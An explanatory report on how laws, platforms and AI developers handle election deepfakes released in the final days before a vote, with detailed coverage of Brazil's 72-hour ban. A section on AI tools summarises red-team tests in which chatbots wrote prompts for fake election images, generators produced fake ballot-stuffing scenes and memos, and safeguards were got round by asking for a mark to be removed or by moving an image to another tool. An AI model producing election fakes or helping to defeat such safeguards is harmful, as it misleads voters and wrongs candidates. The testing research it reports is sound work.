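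The Resilient Media for Democracy Observatory (2026) reported in January 2026 that Britain's Commission was seeking legally enforceable takedown powers, which would go further than warnings. The government rejected a ban on political deepfakes at the end of November, saying that there is no reliable way to tell what is real online, according to *Ministers Reject Ban on AI Deepfakes of Politicians* (Mortimer, 2026). That is a good argument against making platforms filter everything automatically, but a weaker one against orders to remove single items, where the person in the recording can give evidence and an expert can examine the file. The police told the Conservative MP George Freeman that a fake video of him defecting to Reform UK did not meet the test for a crime under the present law.

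### Safeguards against hasty mistakes

A quick decision is more likely to be wrong, and a wrong removal just before a vote can hide true information from the people who need it. For example, a politician caught in a genuine recording has an incentive to call it a deepfake and demand its removal. The Online Information Advisory Committee (2026), which advises Britain's communications regulator, thinks overreacting to false information may be a greater threat than the false information itself.

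The most valuable safeguard is probably to have a judge decide before the platform has to act. France's Conseil constitutionnel, in *Décision n° 2020-801 DC* (2020), struck down most of a law on online hate because it lacked this safeguard. The law would have given platforms one hour to remove terrorist or child abuse material that the authorities had reported, too little time to get a court ruling first. It would also have given them 24 hours to remove obviously hateful content that any user reported, with fines of up to €250,000. The Conseil expected platforms to remove lawful posts to be safe. India's three-hour deadline has a similar weakness when the notice comes from an official, because a platform that doubts the notice has no realistic chance to ask a judge.

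Written reasons take little effort and don't have to slow a decision much. They should identify the item, say which part is false and name the evidence, so that the poster knows what to dispute and journalists can check the decision. Since November 2025, India has required officials to state the legal basis for a removal notice and the exact address of the content. It also requires a senior official to review all the notices once a month. These rules are an improvement, although a monthly review will usually come too late for a vote two days away.

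A platform can restore a post within minutes, but only after somebody has decided that the removal was wrong. India's Grievance Appellate Committee, which hears users' appeals, aims to decide within 30 days, while platforms have three hours to take a post down. A fairer procedure would give an appeal the same number of hours as the original complaint. If there isn't time for that before the polls close, a judge could order a milder remedy, such as a label with a link to the candidate's denial. Voters could still hear the recording, and a mistaken order would do much less harm.

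Orders could also expire soon after the vote unless a court confirms them at a full hearing. This wouldn't undo the effect of a wrongful removal on the election, but it would stop an overnight ruling from becoming permanent and give anonymous or distant posters a chance to be heard. Courts and regulators could publish each order and the later decision on whether it was right. Researchers could then count the mistakes, which they can't do from a total alone, such as India's 11,000.

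## What platforms restrict in the last days

A platform can block an advert or take down a post without waiting for a court, so its own rules can work faster than a removal order. The strictest rules cover paid advertising, which companies review before anyone sees it. Unpaid posts appear immediately, and platforms mostly label them or add context later. AI developers can intervene even earlier, when someone asks a tool to make fake content.

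Many of these rules are voluntary, so companies can drop them. At the Munich Security Conference in February 2024, large technology companies promised to work against deceptive AI content in that year's elections. In August 2026, Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, said in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026) that the agreement's website seemed to be gone. Some US states have tried to bind platforms by law instead, and X has challenged some of those laws in court.

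### Adverts in the final week

Meta blocks new adverts about politics, elections and social issues in the last week of a US general election campaign. It has done so since 2020 and kept the rule for the midterm elections of 3 November 2026 because "there may not be enough time to contest new claims made in ads" (Meta, 2026). Meta applies this argument about rebuttal time only to paid content.

Meta lets adverts keep running if at least one person saw them before the cut-off. In 2024 the cut-off was 12:01 a.m. Pacific time, one week before election day, and after that advertisers could make only limited edits (Meta, 2024). The exemption spares campaigns from losing all their advertising at once, but it also helps attackers who plan ahead. Someone who shows a misleading advert once on the eighth day before the vote can run it all week, while its target cannot place a new advert in reply. Canada's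 exemption for old internet messages has the same flaw.

In 2022, Votebeat reported that the two largest US associations of election administrators also opposed the rule, because it covered their own notices as well. A Connecticut official pointed out that the state might need to tell voters something in the final week that nobody had foreseen before the deadline. Facebook does let officials send free alerts about voting to people in their area, an option candidates don't have.

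A final-week rule also starts too late for many voters. Early voting in Texas began on 19 October 2026, eight days before the final week started.

Google's best-known pause began even later, once the last polls had closed on 5 November 2024. It stopped US election adverts until Google's *Update to Political Content policy* (2024) lifted the restriction on 11 November. Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reported that the pause was meant to limit confusion during the count, including premature claims of victory. Meta also extended its 2024 restriction past election day, and in 2020 it had stopped all political adverts after the polls closed, as Axios reported. Pauses after the polls close may help keep the peace during the count, but they cannot protect anyone's vote from attacks late in the campaign.

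*How we're supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections* (Richardson, 2026), published that September, does not list such a pause among Google's measures. Google may still have used one, since in 2024 it did not tell advertisers about its pause until mid-October.

Google's advertising policy, *Political content*, requires advertisers to obey the election silence in countries that have one, including Argentina and New Zealand. In Chile, Google itself blocks election adverts during the silence, which is more reliable because it doesn't depend on every campaign remembering to switch its adverts off. In India, Google also asks for a certificate from the Election Commission for each election advert, with a few exceptions.

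Even where a paid reply is lawful, the platform may not approve it in time. Google reviews most adverts within one business day, so a candidate who learns of a fake on Saturday evening can't count on approval before a Sunday vote.

Google and Meta have stopped selling political advertising altogether in the European Union. Google changed its policy in September 2025 and Meta followed in early October, just before a new EU regulation on political advertising took full effect. Both complained that the regulation was unclear or unworkable. Google's ban covers adverts by or for parties, candidates and campaign groups, and any advert meant to influence an election, a referendum or legislation, according to Search Engine Land's *Google to restrict political ads in the EU under new policy*. Google also closed its public report on EU political adverts. Older adverts remain in its general advertising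 archive for as long as its retention rules allow, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Updates EU Political Content Policy For September 2025*.

Once Meta stops selling political ads, they can't be used on its platforms to launch a late attack or to answer one. In late October 2025, a fake video announced that Catherine Connolly had withdrawn from Ireland's presidential race. Her campaign could no longer pay Meta to show a denial to the voters most likely to have seen the video.

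### What happened when adverts disappeared from feeds

The best evidence on the effect of political adverts comes from an experiment with 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users, reported in *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram before the 2020 US Election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025). Meta removed political adverts from the feeds of a randomly chosen part of each group for the six weeks before the vote. The other users continued to see them.

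Removing the adverts had no detectable effect on what people knew about politics, how they felt about the candidates, whether they thought the election was legitimate, or whether they donated or voted. One likely reason is that the presidential campaigns aimed most of their adverts at their own supporters, often to ask for money.

So a one-week pause probably changes few votes in an ordinary campaign. The experiment is weaker evidence about a late attack, because Meta was already blocking new adverts in the final week of that campaign, and even the users who kept their adverts saw no new paid accusations in the last days. An average across thousands of routine adverts could also hide the effect of a single convincing fake. The case for Meta's rule therefore depends on rare events that the experiment could not observe. The main objection is that the rule also prevents replies, and nobody has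 counted how many.

### Why the pause leaves organic posts alone

Before running a political advert on Facebook, an advertiser has to get authorisation from Meta and state who is paying, which lets Meta stop all political adverts with one setting. Anyone can publish an unpaid post in seconds, without authorisation and without declaring that it concerns an election. To restrict political posts, Meta would have to pick them out of everything else that people upload.

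A pause on organic posts would also stop candidates' denials, news reports and arguments between friends. A private company would in effect be imposing a broader election silence than most parliaments have passed. That is a good reason not to extend the advertising rule to organic posts, but it means the rule doesn't cover the most likely route for a late fake. The Šimečka recording and the fake Macri video both spread through organic posts. An advertising pause would also not have covered the influencers who praised Mexico's Green party in 2021.

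### Labels, reach and notes

Platforms are strictest with lies about the voting process. Meta says it enforces rules against voter interference and false information on when, where and how to vote, and Google prohibits content that misleads voters on the same points. An official can settle a claim about polling hours, for example, by looking them up. Claims about a candidate's character or past are much harder to judge, and for those the platforms rely mainly on labels and added context.

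Meta requires users to disclose when an unpaid post contains digitally created or altered video that looks photorealistic or audio that sounds realistic. Its 2023 rules on manipulated media did not cover faked audio. Meta also adds an "AI info" label when it detects signals from an AI tool, such as metadata under C2PA, an industry standard for attaching a signed record of a file's origin and edits.

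Both methods work best on people who aren't trying to deceive anyone. The maker of a late fake won't tick the disclosure box, and can remove the metadata or use a tool that never adds any. Even politicians don't always disclose their use of AI. During the 2026 Texas primaries, YouTube marked one AI-made campaign video as "Altered or synthetic content". According to The Texas Tribune (2026), Senator John Cornyn posted another without disclosure, showing a rival, Wesley Hunt, as a "show dog". Few viewers would have mistaken it for real footage, but a realistic fake could go undisclosed in the same way.

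An AI label also doesn't show whether a clip is misleading, since a translated speech and a fabricated confession can get the same label. Where labels are common, some viewers may assume that an unlabeled recording is genuine.

Candidates can ask YouTube to take down AI imagery that uses their likeness, and politicians can now use its tool for detecting such copies, according to Bernard (2026), in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*. Automatic detection could find a fake hours before the candidate would otherwise hear of it. It does not help with a forged memo or an invented scene with no recognisable person in it.

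Limiting a post's reach is milder than removing it. TikTok can keep unverified election claims out of its For You feed, where most users find videos by people they don't follow. The post stays on the author's profile. If it turns out to be genuine, TikTok can start recommending it again, although the election may be over by then.

A second experiment from 2020 tested a broad version of this idea. Guess, Malhotra, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Reshares on social media amplify political news but do not detectably affect beliefs or opinions*, removed reshared posts from some Facebook users' feeds for three months. These users saw much less political news, including less from untrustworthy sources, and knew less about current events afterward. Their political attitudes did not detectably change. Cutting all resharing therefore slows the spread of good information as well as bad, which is an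 argument for limiting only flagged posts.

Meta used to pay fact-checkers in the United States, and posts they rated false often appeared in fewer feeds. In 2025 it replaced them there with Community Notes, modelled on the system at X, and said that a note would not reduce a post's distribution. American adults can apply to write notes, and, as on X, a note needs support from contributors who usually disagree with each other.

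That condition protects against one party's supporters burying the other's posts, but meeting it takes time. If Meta's notes are as slow as those on X, a clip posted on the last evening would typically spread at full speed until well into polling day.

### The case for leaving posts up

Companies defend labels and notes mainly on free-expression grounds. In 2024, Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, argued that removing manipulated media that breaks no other rule restricts speech unnecessarily. Meta agreed to label most such material and keep it online. The company now also argues that notes are less biased than fact-checks because people with different views have to agree on them.

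Labeling a clip also has practical advantages over deleting it. Labeling leaves satire up. As with a court-ordered label, it can also correct what people have already heard, and it does less harm if the clip turns out to be genuine.

These arguments are strong when the context arrives with the post, but much weaker for a fake posted on the last evening, since most of its audience will see it without context. A platform could answer much of the objection by slowing the spread of a flagged clip for a few hours while it checks, then either labelling the clip or letting it spread normally. This would require staff who know the country's language and politics to be on duty through the night before the vote.

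### Refusals by AI tools

An AI developer can refuse to make the fake. OpenAI forbids using its tools to interfere in elections, discourage people from voting or produce campaign messages at scale for or against a candidate. Since an update on 20 October 2026, OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) has also described a technical limit. When a user asks for an image of election interference, or one that might discourage voting, the tool draws a cartoon instead of a realistic photograph, which still allows commentary but makes the picture useless as evidence.

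Google said in September 2026 that it was adding protections against misleading election images. Other developers have published less. In a June 2026 comparison, Bernard found no clear election policy at xAI, the maker of Grok, and nothing in Meta's election statement about safeguards for its own AI models. Microsoft did not appear to have updated its commitments since the previous election cycle.

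Between February and August 2026, the Brennan Center tested how such policies worked in practice. Ahmed (2026) describes the first part of the test in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*. Researchers posed as believers in election conspiracies, drawing on the profiles and posts of real election deniers. They put false claims about rigged machines or mass fraud to six chatbots and kept pressing. All six disputed every claim, but a third of the responses contained a factual error, and a third had broken links or misleading citations.

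The second part tested whether AI tools would make false evidence. The researchers asked chatbots to write a hundred prompts for deceptive images and other media. Most refused, but Grok wrote all hundred, although it warned that some of the material could lead to unrest. The researchers then gave the prompts to a range of generators, and every one produced some convincing fakes. These included a person stuffing ballots into a drop box, a federal memo reporting millions of ineligible voters and a raid on a voter registration drive.

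The safeguards were often easy to undo. One version of ChatGPT would make a Homeland Security memo only with a mark showing that it was fictional, but a faster version removed the mark on request. Runway, a video and image generator, made a picture of someone tampering with mail but left out the ballots. The researchers uploaded the picture to Gemini, which added them.

The Runway example matters most for a late attack, because an attacker needs only one tool that allows the request. Some image and voice models run on the user's own computer, where no company can block the request.

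In October 2026 the researchers repeated the image test on six generators. Ahmed and Doyle (2026) report in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images* that only OpenAI had made real safety improvements. Its tool now answered with cartoons, and its faster version no longer produced the realistic memo. Gemini had stopped putting a visible watermark on its images. Meta AI, which had refused in April to make a fake executive order on mail voting, now made one, though with some garbled text.

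These tests show what a persistent user can obtain, which is what matters in a deliberate attack. They don't show how many people try, or how many voters the results would fool. The prompts also focused on fraud in the voting process. Columbia Journalism Review reports a separate test, by the Tow Center, a journalism research centre, of whether tools will depict particular politicians. The centre asked six generators to place fifteen politicians and other public figures at a protest. Grok allowed anything, ChatGPT's image generator allowed about half of the figures, and Sora, then OpenAI's new video app, was highly restrictive.

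Text tools can also help an attack by writing posts and inventing people to publish them. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports that two of its Claude models, which do not generate images or audio, responded appropriately to 99.8% and 100% of 600 single election requests, half of them harmful. In longer simulated conversations that imitated an influence operation step by step, the figures fell to 90% and 94%. Anthropic ran these tests itself, without the extra monitoring it applies to its public products.

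Monitoring catches some operations, but sometimes only after their stories have reached readers. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that it had stopped Iranian operatives who used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists. The operatives had tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories, and legitimate outlets published some.

### Asking a chatbot whether a clip is real

Voters who doubt a late clip increasingly ask an AI tool about it. The third part of the Brennan Center's study tested how well this works by showing chatbots the fake images. Most chatbots failed to recognise the images as fake, including ones they had generated themselves. Some linked them to real events or credited them to real photographers.

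California's AI Transparency Act offers a remedy for some of these images. Since 2 August 2026, it has required large AI companies to embed data about an image's origin and to offer free detection tools. But it doesn't require companies to make their chatbots read each other's data. Ahmed (2026), in *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law*, found that most chatbots didn't check for this data. Norden named Gemini as the exception. It checked the metadata and, when it found none, told the user to look for other evidence, which is correct because missing metadata doesn't show whether an image is real.

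Chatbots have also become a source of ordinary election information. Bernard notes that Google's default search still leaves out AI answers on elections, while Gemini and the search engine's AI Mode now give them. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all draw on Democracy Works, a nonprofit that collects voting rules and polling locations, or direct users to it. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports on a Forum AI study in which nearly 36% of four leading chatbots' answers about elections contained a factual error. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) tested six models on 2,400 prompts and found no clear relationship between a model's citations and its accuracy.

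Before Brazil's 2026 elections, some chatbots recommended candidates, which Brazilian electoral rules forbid, according to the OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread Election Misinformation and Recommend Candidates in Brazil* (2026).

The age of a false claim probably matters a lot. The Brennan Center used old conspiracy theories that fact-checkers have answered many times. NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, asked 30 questions about newer Chinese, Iranian and Russian falsehoods, which first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that chatbots still did well, though some AI summaries above search results did worse.

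AI tools have more difficulty checking claims that are only days or hours old. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video appeared that falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate, of misconduct. The video was probably AI-made and had links to Russia. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated the video's falsehoods. A voter who used those tools to check the accusation could have become more convinced that it was true.

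### What EU law requires near a vote

The European Union has turned part of this voluntary system into legal duties, through three laws with different starting dates.

| EU law | In application since | Main duty near a vote |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act | August 2023 for the first very large platforms; February 2024 in full | Assess and reduce risks to elections |
| Regulation on political advertising | 10 October 2025, for most of its rules | In the last month, handle complaints about election adverts within 48 hours |
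| AI Act, transparency rules | 2 August 2026, with a little longer for generators already on the market to mark their output | Mark AI-made content and disclose deepfakes |

The Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must assess how their services could harm elections and take reasonable measures against those risks, or face fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. The European Commission published election guidelines in March 2024, recommending staff with local knowledge, clear labels on deepfakes, limits on the spread of harmful falsehoods and a team ready to respond to sudden incidents. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission can ask a platform that ignores them to prove that its own measures are equally effective.

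None of this gives a candidate a decision within a fixed number of hours. The Commission supervises a platform's system as a whole, and its investigations take far longer than a campaign. Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election on 6 December 2024, after allegations of a coordinated campaign on TikTok. Eleven days later, the Commission opened formal proceedings against TikTok over its handling of election risks. The threat of a large fine may lead platforms to prepare better for the next election, but the process is too slow to get a fake corrected during the current one.

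The advertising regulation sets a 48-hour deadline for handling complaints, which is too long when a complaint is made on the eve of a vote. It also exempts opinions that people express in a personal capacity, so it doesn't cover the typical unpaid post. Since Meta and Google no longer accept political adverts in the EU, complaints to them will mostly concern adverts they failed to block.

The AI Act requires developers to mark their systems' output in a form that software can detect, and requires anyone who uses a system to make a deepfake to disclose that it is artificial. The act's definition of a deepfake includes realistic fakes of places and events as well as people. But the duty to disclose does not cover private, non-professional use, and an anonymous attacker will ignore it. The marking duty is more promising because it applies before the file reaches the attacker, but it helps only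 if the mark survives editing and the platform where the clip appears checks for it.

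## Brazil's 72-hour ban on AI-made content about candidates

*Resolução nº 23.755* (2026), issued by Brazil's Superior Electoral Court (TSE), bans new AI-made content that uses the image, voice or statements of a candidate or public figure from 72 hours before the end of voting until 24 hours after it. The ban applies even if the content is labelled as AI-made, whereas EU law generally requires someone who publishes a deepfake to disclose that it is artificial. Brazil's ban creates an AI content window, a fixed period around a vote in which some or all synthetic media about candidates is forbidden or must meet extra rules. It first applied at the general election of 4 October 2026, and then at the presidential runoff on 25 October between President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and Senator Flávio Bolsonaro.

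Brazil's electoral court (TSE) writes the country's detailed campaign rules and also judges disputes about them. By law it must issue the rules by 5 March of an election year. Its seven judges approved this resolution unanimously on 2 March, after a public hearing and 326 suggestions. According to the TSE's *Boletim da Diretoria de Assuntos Internacionais* (2026), Justice Dias Toffoli told a seminar that this arrangement let Brazil respond to new technology faster than ordinary legislation could. The arrangement also concentrates a lot of power. Justice Kassio Nunes Marques drafted the resolution, and by October, as the court's president, he was ordering posts removed and publicly assessing how the election had gone.

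### What the window covers

The ban covers unpaid posts as well as advertising. Nobody may publish, republish or pay to promote the content, even if it is labeled as AI-made.

In principle, officials can apply the 72-hour ban faster than a ban on falsehoods because they don't have to decide whether a clip is misleading. They only have to decide whether it is new, made or altered with AI, and about a candidate or public figure. They can easily check when a clip was posted, but it is much harder to establish that AI was used unless the maker has labelled it. The ban is therefore easiest to enforce against people who disclose that they used AI.

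Nunes Marques told the other judges that the aim was to prevent "unwanted surprises" in the most critical period of the election. Toffoli called the window a "technological silence" and said it was an attempt to reduce the spread of misleading content. Neither reason explains very well why a clearly labelled cartoon should be illegal. A better argument for including labelled content is practical. People can crop out a label when they repost a video, and under a flat ban judges don't have to decide the night before the vote whether a label was large enough.

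*Resolução 23.755/2026 do TSE e a propaganda eleitoral na internet* (Boselli, Nóbrega and colleagues, 2026) is a joint analysis by Article 19, a free-expression organisation, and two Brazilian research groups. They presume that the court wanted to prevent a repeat of the fake Macri video in Buenos Aires. They welcome several parts of the resolution but doubt that the 72-hour window adds much and find its wording unclear.

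Including public figures makes sense, because a fake doesn't have to show a candidate to affect a vote. During Brazil's 2022 presidential campaign, a manipulated video showed the television presenter Renata Vasconcellos announcing poll results with the candidates in the wrong order. But the March resolution does not define a public figure. In September 2026 the court ordered Flávio Bolsonaro to delete a deepfake video linking Lula's son to the diversion of social security money, according to Tarde's *TSE manda apagar vídeo de Flávio Bolsonaro que associa Lulinha a desvios* (2026). It isn't obvious whether a president's son counts as a public figure under the resolution.

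The word "new" is harder to interpret. Suppose a campaign posts a labelled AI video on the Wednesday, before the window opens, and a supporter shares it on the Friday. The supporter has republished the video, but it was already online. If "new" means first published inside the window, the supporter has not broken the rule, and campaigns can post many AI videos just before the deadline, as advertisers can under Meta's final-week rule. If it means new to the supporter's account, millions of people could break the rule by sharing a video.

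Another article of the same rules may give ordinary voters some protection. It lets courts limit what an identifiable voter writes online only if the content offends a candidate's or party's honour or image, or spreads facts known to be false. A voter's joke that is labelled as AI-made may do neither, but the 72-hour ban, read literally, still forbids it.

### From Thursday afternoon to Monday afternoon

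Polls were open from 8 am to 5 pm, Brasília time, on both Sundays. Under the resolution, the 72 hours run back from the end of the vote (*término do pleito*). If that means the close of polls, the window opened at 5 pm on the Thursday, 63 hours before voting began, and lasted 96 hours, until 5 pm on the Monday.

Yuge (2026), in *Tribunal Superior Eleitoral aperta regras contra deepfakes e desinformação*, counts the 72 hours back from the opening of the polls, so the ban starts at 8 am on the Thursday. By that count, a labelled AI video posted at noon on the Thursday was illegal, though it was lawful under the resolution's wording. Toffoli spoke only of 72 hours before the elections.

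| Event | First round | Runoff |
|---|---|---|
| Window opens, counting back from the opening of the polls | Thursday 1 October, 8 am | Thursday 22 October, 8 am |
| Window opens, counting back from the end of voting | Thursday 1 October, 5 pm | Thursday 22 October, 5 pm |
| Ban on paid promotion begins | Friday 2 October | Friday 23 October |
| Last day of ordinary campaigning | Saturday 3 October | Saturday 24 October |
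| Voting | Sunday 4 October | Sunday 25 October |
| Window closes, counting from the end of voting | Monday 5 October, 5 pm | Monday 26 October, 5 pm |

Ordinary campaigning continued for most of the 72 hours before the vote. On the eve of the runoff, iG's *Hojé é o último dia para qualquer tipo de propaganda eleitoral* (2026) reported that it was the last day for loudspeakers, leaflets and motorcades. So from Thursday to Saturday a candidate could answer an illegal fake with a genuine video or a rally. This is the ban's biggest advantage over election silence, which also restricts much of what a candidate could do in reply.

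That advantage shrinks as the vote approaches. From the Friday before the vote, candidates could no longer pay to promote a reply. On polling day all campaigning stops, so a candidate targeted by a fake released that Sunday morning has the same difficulty replying as a candidate under any other election silence.

A reply to a fake can also violate the 72-hour ban. Candidates often rebut a fake by showing part of it with the word "false" across the screen, which republishes AI-made content about a candidate. The ban has no express exception for corrections or news reports. Judges would probably allow them because the resolution regulates campaign propaganda, but an automatic filter might remove the rebuttal along with the fake.

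If a campaign obeys the ban, its opponents have at least 63 hours before the polls open to answer its last AI-made video. At the rate in the earlier worked example, checkers would catch about 93% of fakes in that time. The ban also covers the 24 hours after the vote, presumably to guard against fake concession speeches and invented confessions of fraud while people are still absorbing the result, since it is too late by then to protect anyone's ballot.

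### The overlap with Brazil's year-round deepfake ban

Brazil had already restricted AI in campaigns in 2024. Anyone who uses AI-made images or sound in election propaganda must disclose this prominently and name the technology. The court also banned using deepfakes to help or harm a candidate at any point in a campaign, even if the person shown agreed. A third rule from that year forbids paid online promotion of any election propaganda, AI-made or not, from 48 hours before the vote until 24 hours after it.

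The year-round ban defined a deepfake as synthetic audio or video made to create, replace or alter the image or voice of a living, dead or fictional person. Boselli and colleagues point out that, read literally, this covers almost every AI-made video of a candidate, whether or not it could fool anyone. On that reading, the 72-hour ban mostly forbids what was already illegal. They think the court probably meant to ban even lawful, labelled content for a few days, but that the wording is unclear.

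For a while, the court read the ban literally. In a judgment on the 2024 race for mayor of Fortaleza, the TSE (2026) held that digital manipulation for electoral purposes breaks the ban, even without proof that it could mislead a voter. In May 2026 the judges unanimously rejected an appeal by Evandro Leitão, a mayoral candidate, after an earlier decision had reinstated a fine.

The court narrowed the definition in a case about Senator Flávio Bolsonaro. At his party's convention in São Paulo in July 2026, a video showed an AI-generated version of his father, the imprisoned former president Jair Bolsonaro, urging supporters to back his son. On 1 September the judges voted 4–3 not to punish the senator (AP, 2026). They reasoned that the video was for a private event before his candidacy was official, and was not a political advert for public airing.

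In a separate 5–2 vote, the judges decided that content must look real enough to pass for a genuine recording to count as a deepfake, according to Meio News' *TSE define condições para conteúdo de IA ser considerado deepfake* (2026), and the ban applies only to electoral propaganda.

Under the 5–2 ruling, an AI cartoon of a candidate no longer counts as a deepfake, so a campaign can publish one with a label for most of the campaign but must stop on the last Thursday. The 72-hour ban therefore covers content that is otherwise allowed, which answers much of the criticism that it overlaps with other rules. However, most of the additional content it bans is unlikely to deceive anyone.

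The table applies the resolution's wording and the September rulings to some common cases, assuming that each item is new and otherwise lawful.

| Content | Earlier in the campaign | Inside the window |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic fake video, used as propaganda, of a candidate withdrawing | Banned | Banned |
| Labelled AI cartoon of a candidate, used as propaganda | Lawful | Banned |
| Realistic AI-made voter who does not exist, used as propaganda | Banned | Still banned, but by the year-round rule |
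| Genuine recording of a candidate, with no AI editing | Lawful | Lawful until ordinary campaigning ends |
| A fake that one person sends privately to a friend who agreed to receive messages | Outside the propaganda rules | Outside the propaganda rules |

Ferreira (2026) reported in August, in *Eleitores gerados por IA fazem campanha no TikTok e põem em xeque*, that AI-made videos of invented voters declaring their choice for president had 7.4 million views on TikTok. The 72-hour ban doesn't clearly cover a person who is neither a candidate nor a public figure, although it could apply if the invented voter quotes a candidate. The year-round ban is broader on this point because it includes fictional people.

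The 4–3 ruling may narrow the window in another way. The window is part of an article on AI in electoral propaganda, so it probably covers only propaganda. Candidacies are official by the last three days, but a party might still try to show an AI endorsement at a closed meeting on the Friday. If a guest filmed the screen and posted the clip, that would be a new publication, and the party could plausibly deny having wanted the clip posted.

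### Removal without waiting for a ruling

If a post violates the 72-hour ban, the platform must remove it immediately, either on its own initiative or on a court's order. The rule sets no deadline in hours. A platform that recognises a breach doesn't have to wait for a court's decision, which is the slowest step in the French and Polish procedures. Toffoli noted that Brazilian judges can also act without waiting for a complaint. A platform that leaves the post up can be jointly liable for it.

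Brazil's rules also deal with copies better than an order that lists web addresses. Once a platform knows that an electoral court has ordered content removed, it must remove identical or substantially equivalent posts without a new order. The court can also have other platforms notified so that they act before the content spreads there.

A platform that may be liable for leaving a post up has good reason to delete anything doubtful, which raises the risk of mistaken removals, as with France's law on online hate. The Brazilian resolution gives some users the right to know why a platform removed their post and to appeal. However, Boselli and colleagues read this as covering only the paid promotion of certain material, such as false claims about voting machines and incitement against democracy. On that reading, someone whose unpaid post is removed during the 72-hour ban has no comparable guarantee.

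A candidate who breaches the ban can have the post deleted and face the same kind of investigation as for a deepfake. Toffoli warned that those who abused AI would lose their seats. The threat of losing a seat is a stronger deterrent than a fine for candidates, but not for anonymous accounts.

### Who has to prove that a recording is real

Judges can reverse the burden of proof in cases about synthetic content, including breaches of the 72-hour ban. Normally the complainant has to show that a post is unlawful. If proving digital manipulation would be excessively burdensome, a judge can issue a reasoned decision requiring the person behind the post to prove that it is lawful. That person must then show how and at which stages they used AI, and that the information is true.

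This helps the victim of a good fake, such as Šimečka, who could not easily have proved that a phone call never happened.

Boselli and colleagues accept that the court meant well, but warn that campaigns could use the rule against authentic recordings. Someone who films a candidate on a phone may have no technical record showing that AI wasn't used. Someone who only reposted the video can't show how another person made it. Editing apps that people use informally often keep no records, and AI detectors make too many mistakes to settle whether a recording is authentic.

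The danger is greatest inside the 72-hour window. Suppose a genuine recording of a candidate taking a bribe appears on the Friday evening before the vote. The candidate calls it AI-made, and a judge asks the person who posted it to prove otherwise. If that person is an anonymous employee who is afraid to come forward, the recording may disappear until after the vote. Outside the window, the main question would be whether the recording is false, but inside it the candidate could also point to any sign of AI editing. Taken literally, the ban could apply even if someone had only used an AI filter to remove background noise.

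A judge could reduce this risk by reversing the burden of proof only after the complainant has produced some real evidence of manipulation. The resolution requires the judge to give reasons but doesn't set that condition. It also lets electoral courts make agreements with universities and other bodies for expert help. This is a better response to the technical difficulty, provided an expert is available at the weekend.

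### Chatbots and private messages

The resolution also restricts AI tools that voters consult. Providers must not let the tools rank or recommend candidates, give an opinion on the election or suggest how to vote, even if the user asks. These restrictions also apply outside the 72-hour window. According to a survey that Boselli and colleagues cite, 9.7% of Brazilians used chatbots as a source of information in 2025, including 13.3% of those aged 25 to 34.

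For *Boca de IA* (2026), the Institute for Technology and Society in Rio (ITS Rio) asked AI systems "who should I vote for?" in March, before the ban, and again in May, about two months into it. The OECD reported that some chatbots recommended candidates in 2026 despite the rule.

Private messages are the largest gap in the ban. The propaganda rules don't apply to messages that an individual sends privately or in a restricted group to people who have agreed to receive them. A fake passed from one family group to another can therefore remain outside the ban right up to polling day. The exemption protects private conversation, but it also makes the rule weakest where journalists are least likely to notice a fake.

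### What happened before the first round

People published many deepfakes during the campaign despite the year-round ban. Meio News' *Deepfakes circulam nas redes durante campanha eleitoral mesmo com proibição* (2026) reports that researchers found 554 in 40 days. Of 920 items that the monitoring project Vigia analysed, only 371, about 40%, disclosed that AI had made or altered them.

The people behind the other 60% had already ignored the duty to label, so there is little reason to expect them to obey the stricter 72-hour ban. If everyone who labelled their content obeyed the ban and everyone else ignored it, voters would see less AI-made content in the last three days, but none of it would be labelled. A flat ban creates this risk, though nobody has shown that this happened.

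The court did enforce the year-round rules against prominent politicians. Besides the September order about Lula's son, Justice André Mendonça ordered the removal of a deepfake that linked Flávio Bolsonaro to the banker Daniel Vorcaro, and proposed criteria for telling deepfakes from other synthetic content (Abrão, 2026, *Mendonça manda remover deepfake que associa Flávio a Vorcaro*). These orders came in August and September, before the 72-hour window, so they are evidence only about ordinary removal procedures.

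The court also tried to find fakes earlier. In late August it launched a tool with Google to track AI-made material that misuses politicians' identities, according to O Dia's *TSE e Google lançam ferramenta para proteger candidatos de deepfakes* (2026). Justice Floriano de Azevedo Marques had defended preventive measures of this kind in June, as Coutinho's *TSE aposta em cooperação com plataformas e restrições a conteúdo sintético* (2026) reported.

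### The votes of 4 and 25 October

Late on 4 October, Nunes Marques said that the first round had gone normally. He reported fewer complaints about disinformation (Senado Notícias, *TSE destaca normalidade no 1º turno e redução das denúncias de desinformação*, 2026) and ruled out foreign interference (O Dia, *Nunes Marques descarta interferência estrangeira no pleito*, 2026). He also thought the court's plan with the platforms had worked (Maia, *Nunes Marques diz que El Niño e abstenção são principais preocupações*, 2026).

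This is weak evidence that the window worked. Complaints can fall because there are fewer fakes, but also because people don't notice them or have stopped reporting them. Nunes Marques was also judging a rule he had drafted. The first reports of his remarks appeared before 11:30 pm, when the window had more than 17 hours left.

Melo (2026), in *Plataformas mantêm anúncios e recomendações políticas irregulares no dia da votação*, reported for the news outlet Agência Pública that independent monitoring found platforms still carrying irregular political adverts and recommendations on polling day. Some scam adverts imitated the TSE and told people they could vote online. Platforms can review adverts before showing them, so if they failed to keep these out, they probably missed some organic AI content as well.

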